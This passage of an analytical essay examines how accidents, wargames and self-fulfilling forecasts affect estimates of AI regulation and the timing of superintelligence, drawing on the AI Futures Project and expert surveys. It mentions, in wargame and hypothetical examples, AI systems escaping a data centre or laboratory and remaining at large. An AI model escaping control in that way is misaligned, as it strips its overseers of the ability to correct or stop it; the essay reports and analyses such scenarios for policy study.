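- **Fast progress leaves governments no time.** They regulate in 40% of the slow futures and in none of the fast ones. The chance is 70%.

A forecaster who ignored the connection would estimate 66%, which is four points too high or too low, depending on whether fear or lack of time influences governments more. This error is small compared with the effect of q itself.

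Both influences appear in the roughly 100 exercises the AI Futures Project has run, in which players take the roles of governments, companies and AI systems. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that leaders often let matters become extreme and then reversed course after a specific incident, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, but usually too late. In perhaps three or four of the games, a rogue AI prompted an international agreement to shut down AI development, but the AI was still at large when the game ended. The players aren't real presidents, so these frequencies are weak evidence of what governments would do. But the games illustrate why q should count only regulation that arrives in time.

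The Hugging Face incident is a small test of how forecasts change after a real accident. According to Frazier on Lawfare, Kokotajlo's estimate for Plan A rose afterward from 15% to 18%, while his estimate for racing ahead, the default, fell from 30% to 20%. Seven of the ten points that racing ahead lost therefore went to options other than Plan A. In the example, raising q by three points makes superintelligence by 2035 about two points less likely.

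Worse accidents might have a greater effect. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, an even chance that it happens by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance by 2035. If governments would adopt strong regulation in half of the futures with such an event and in a tenth of the others, q would be about 22%.

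Whether regulation after an accident slows AI research depends on the kind of accident as well as its size. Panel members most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. After a power grid failure, a legislature might restrict the use of AI in power grids, which would not slow the research. An AI that escaped from a laboratory would be a much more obvious reason to restrict the laboratories.

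### Forecasts that influence the outcome

A forecast about AI can change the outcome it predicts by influencing what governments do. *AI 2027* has had millions of readers, including Vice President JD Vance, according to 80,000 Hours. If leaders read that superintelligence is coming whatever they do, they have less reason to negotiate, and a race becomes more likely.

The earlier stag hunt between the United States and China shows how this could happen. If the risk of losing control of AI is 10%, each government should pause only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Both governments would therefore race if they believed a forecast that put the chance of a joint pause at 18%, and pause if they believed one that put it at 60%. Either forecast would then look correct. The technology and the dangers are the same in both cases, so the fact that a race happened would not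 show that it was inevitable.

Richard Ngo, a critic of the AI Futures Project, thinks its work inadvertently reinforces a harmful story about a race with China. As Kokotajlo summarised the criticism on Lawfare, it might be better to deny that there is a race to win, since the winner would lose control of its AI. Kokotajlo conceded that Ngo might be right, but said policymakers already think in terms of a race and the group wanted to address them in those terms.

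A forecast can also make itself wrong by changing policy. *AI 2027* ended in disaster, but it was written in the hope that governments would prevent one. If it helped persuade a president to slow AI down, its dates would turn out wrong because people had believed it. Anyone who scores forecasts should therefore check whether a missed date reflects a mistake about AI or a change in policy.

Policymakers face a further problem because q depends partly on their own decisions. Suppose an American president is deciding whether to seek an agreement with China, and an attempt would have a 40% chance of success. An outside observer who gives the president an even chance of trying would put q at 20% and the chance of superintelligence by 2035 at 66%. An investor or a pension fund could sensibly use that 66% figure.

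The observer's 66% is the wrong number for the president because it averages the chances under the president's two choices. The chance is 80% if the president doesn't try, since q is then zero, and 52% if the president does try, since q is then 40%. A president who read 66% as a fact about the world would overlook that their own decision changes the chance by 28 points.

Most policymakers have much less influence than a president. A senator whose vote raises q by one point reduces the chance of superintelligence by 2035 by 0.7 points. But the senator should still compare the outcomes of voting for and against the bill. An observer's estimate that the bill will probably fail can help the senator decide how to spend time and whom to persuade, but it isn't a reason to vote against the bill, because it is partly based on guesses about how senators like this one will vote.
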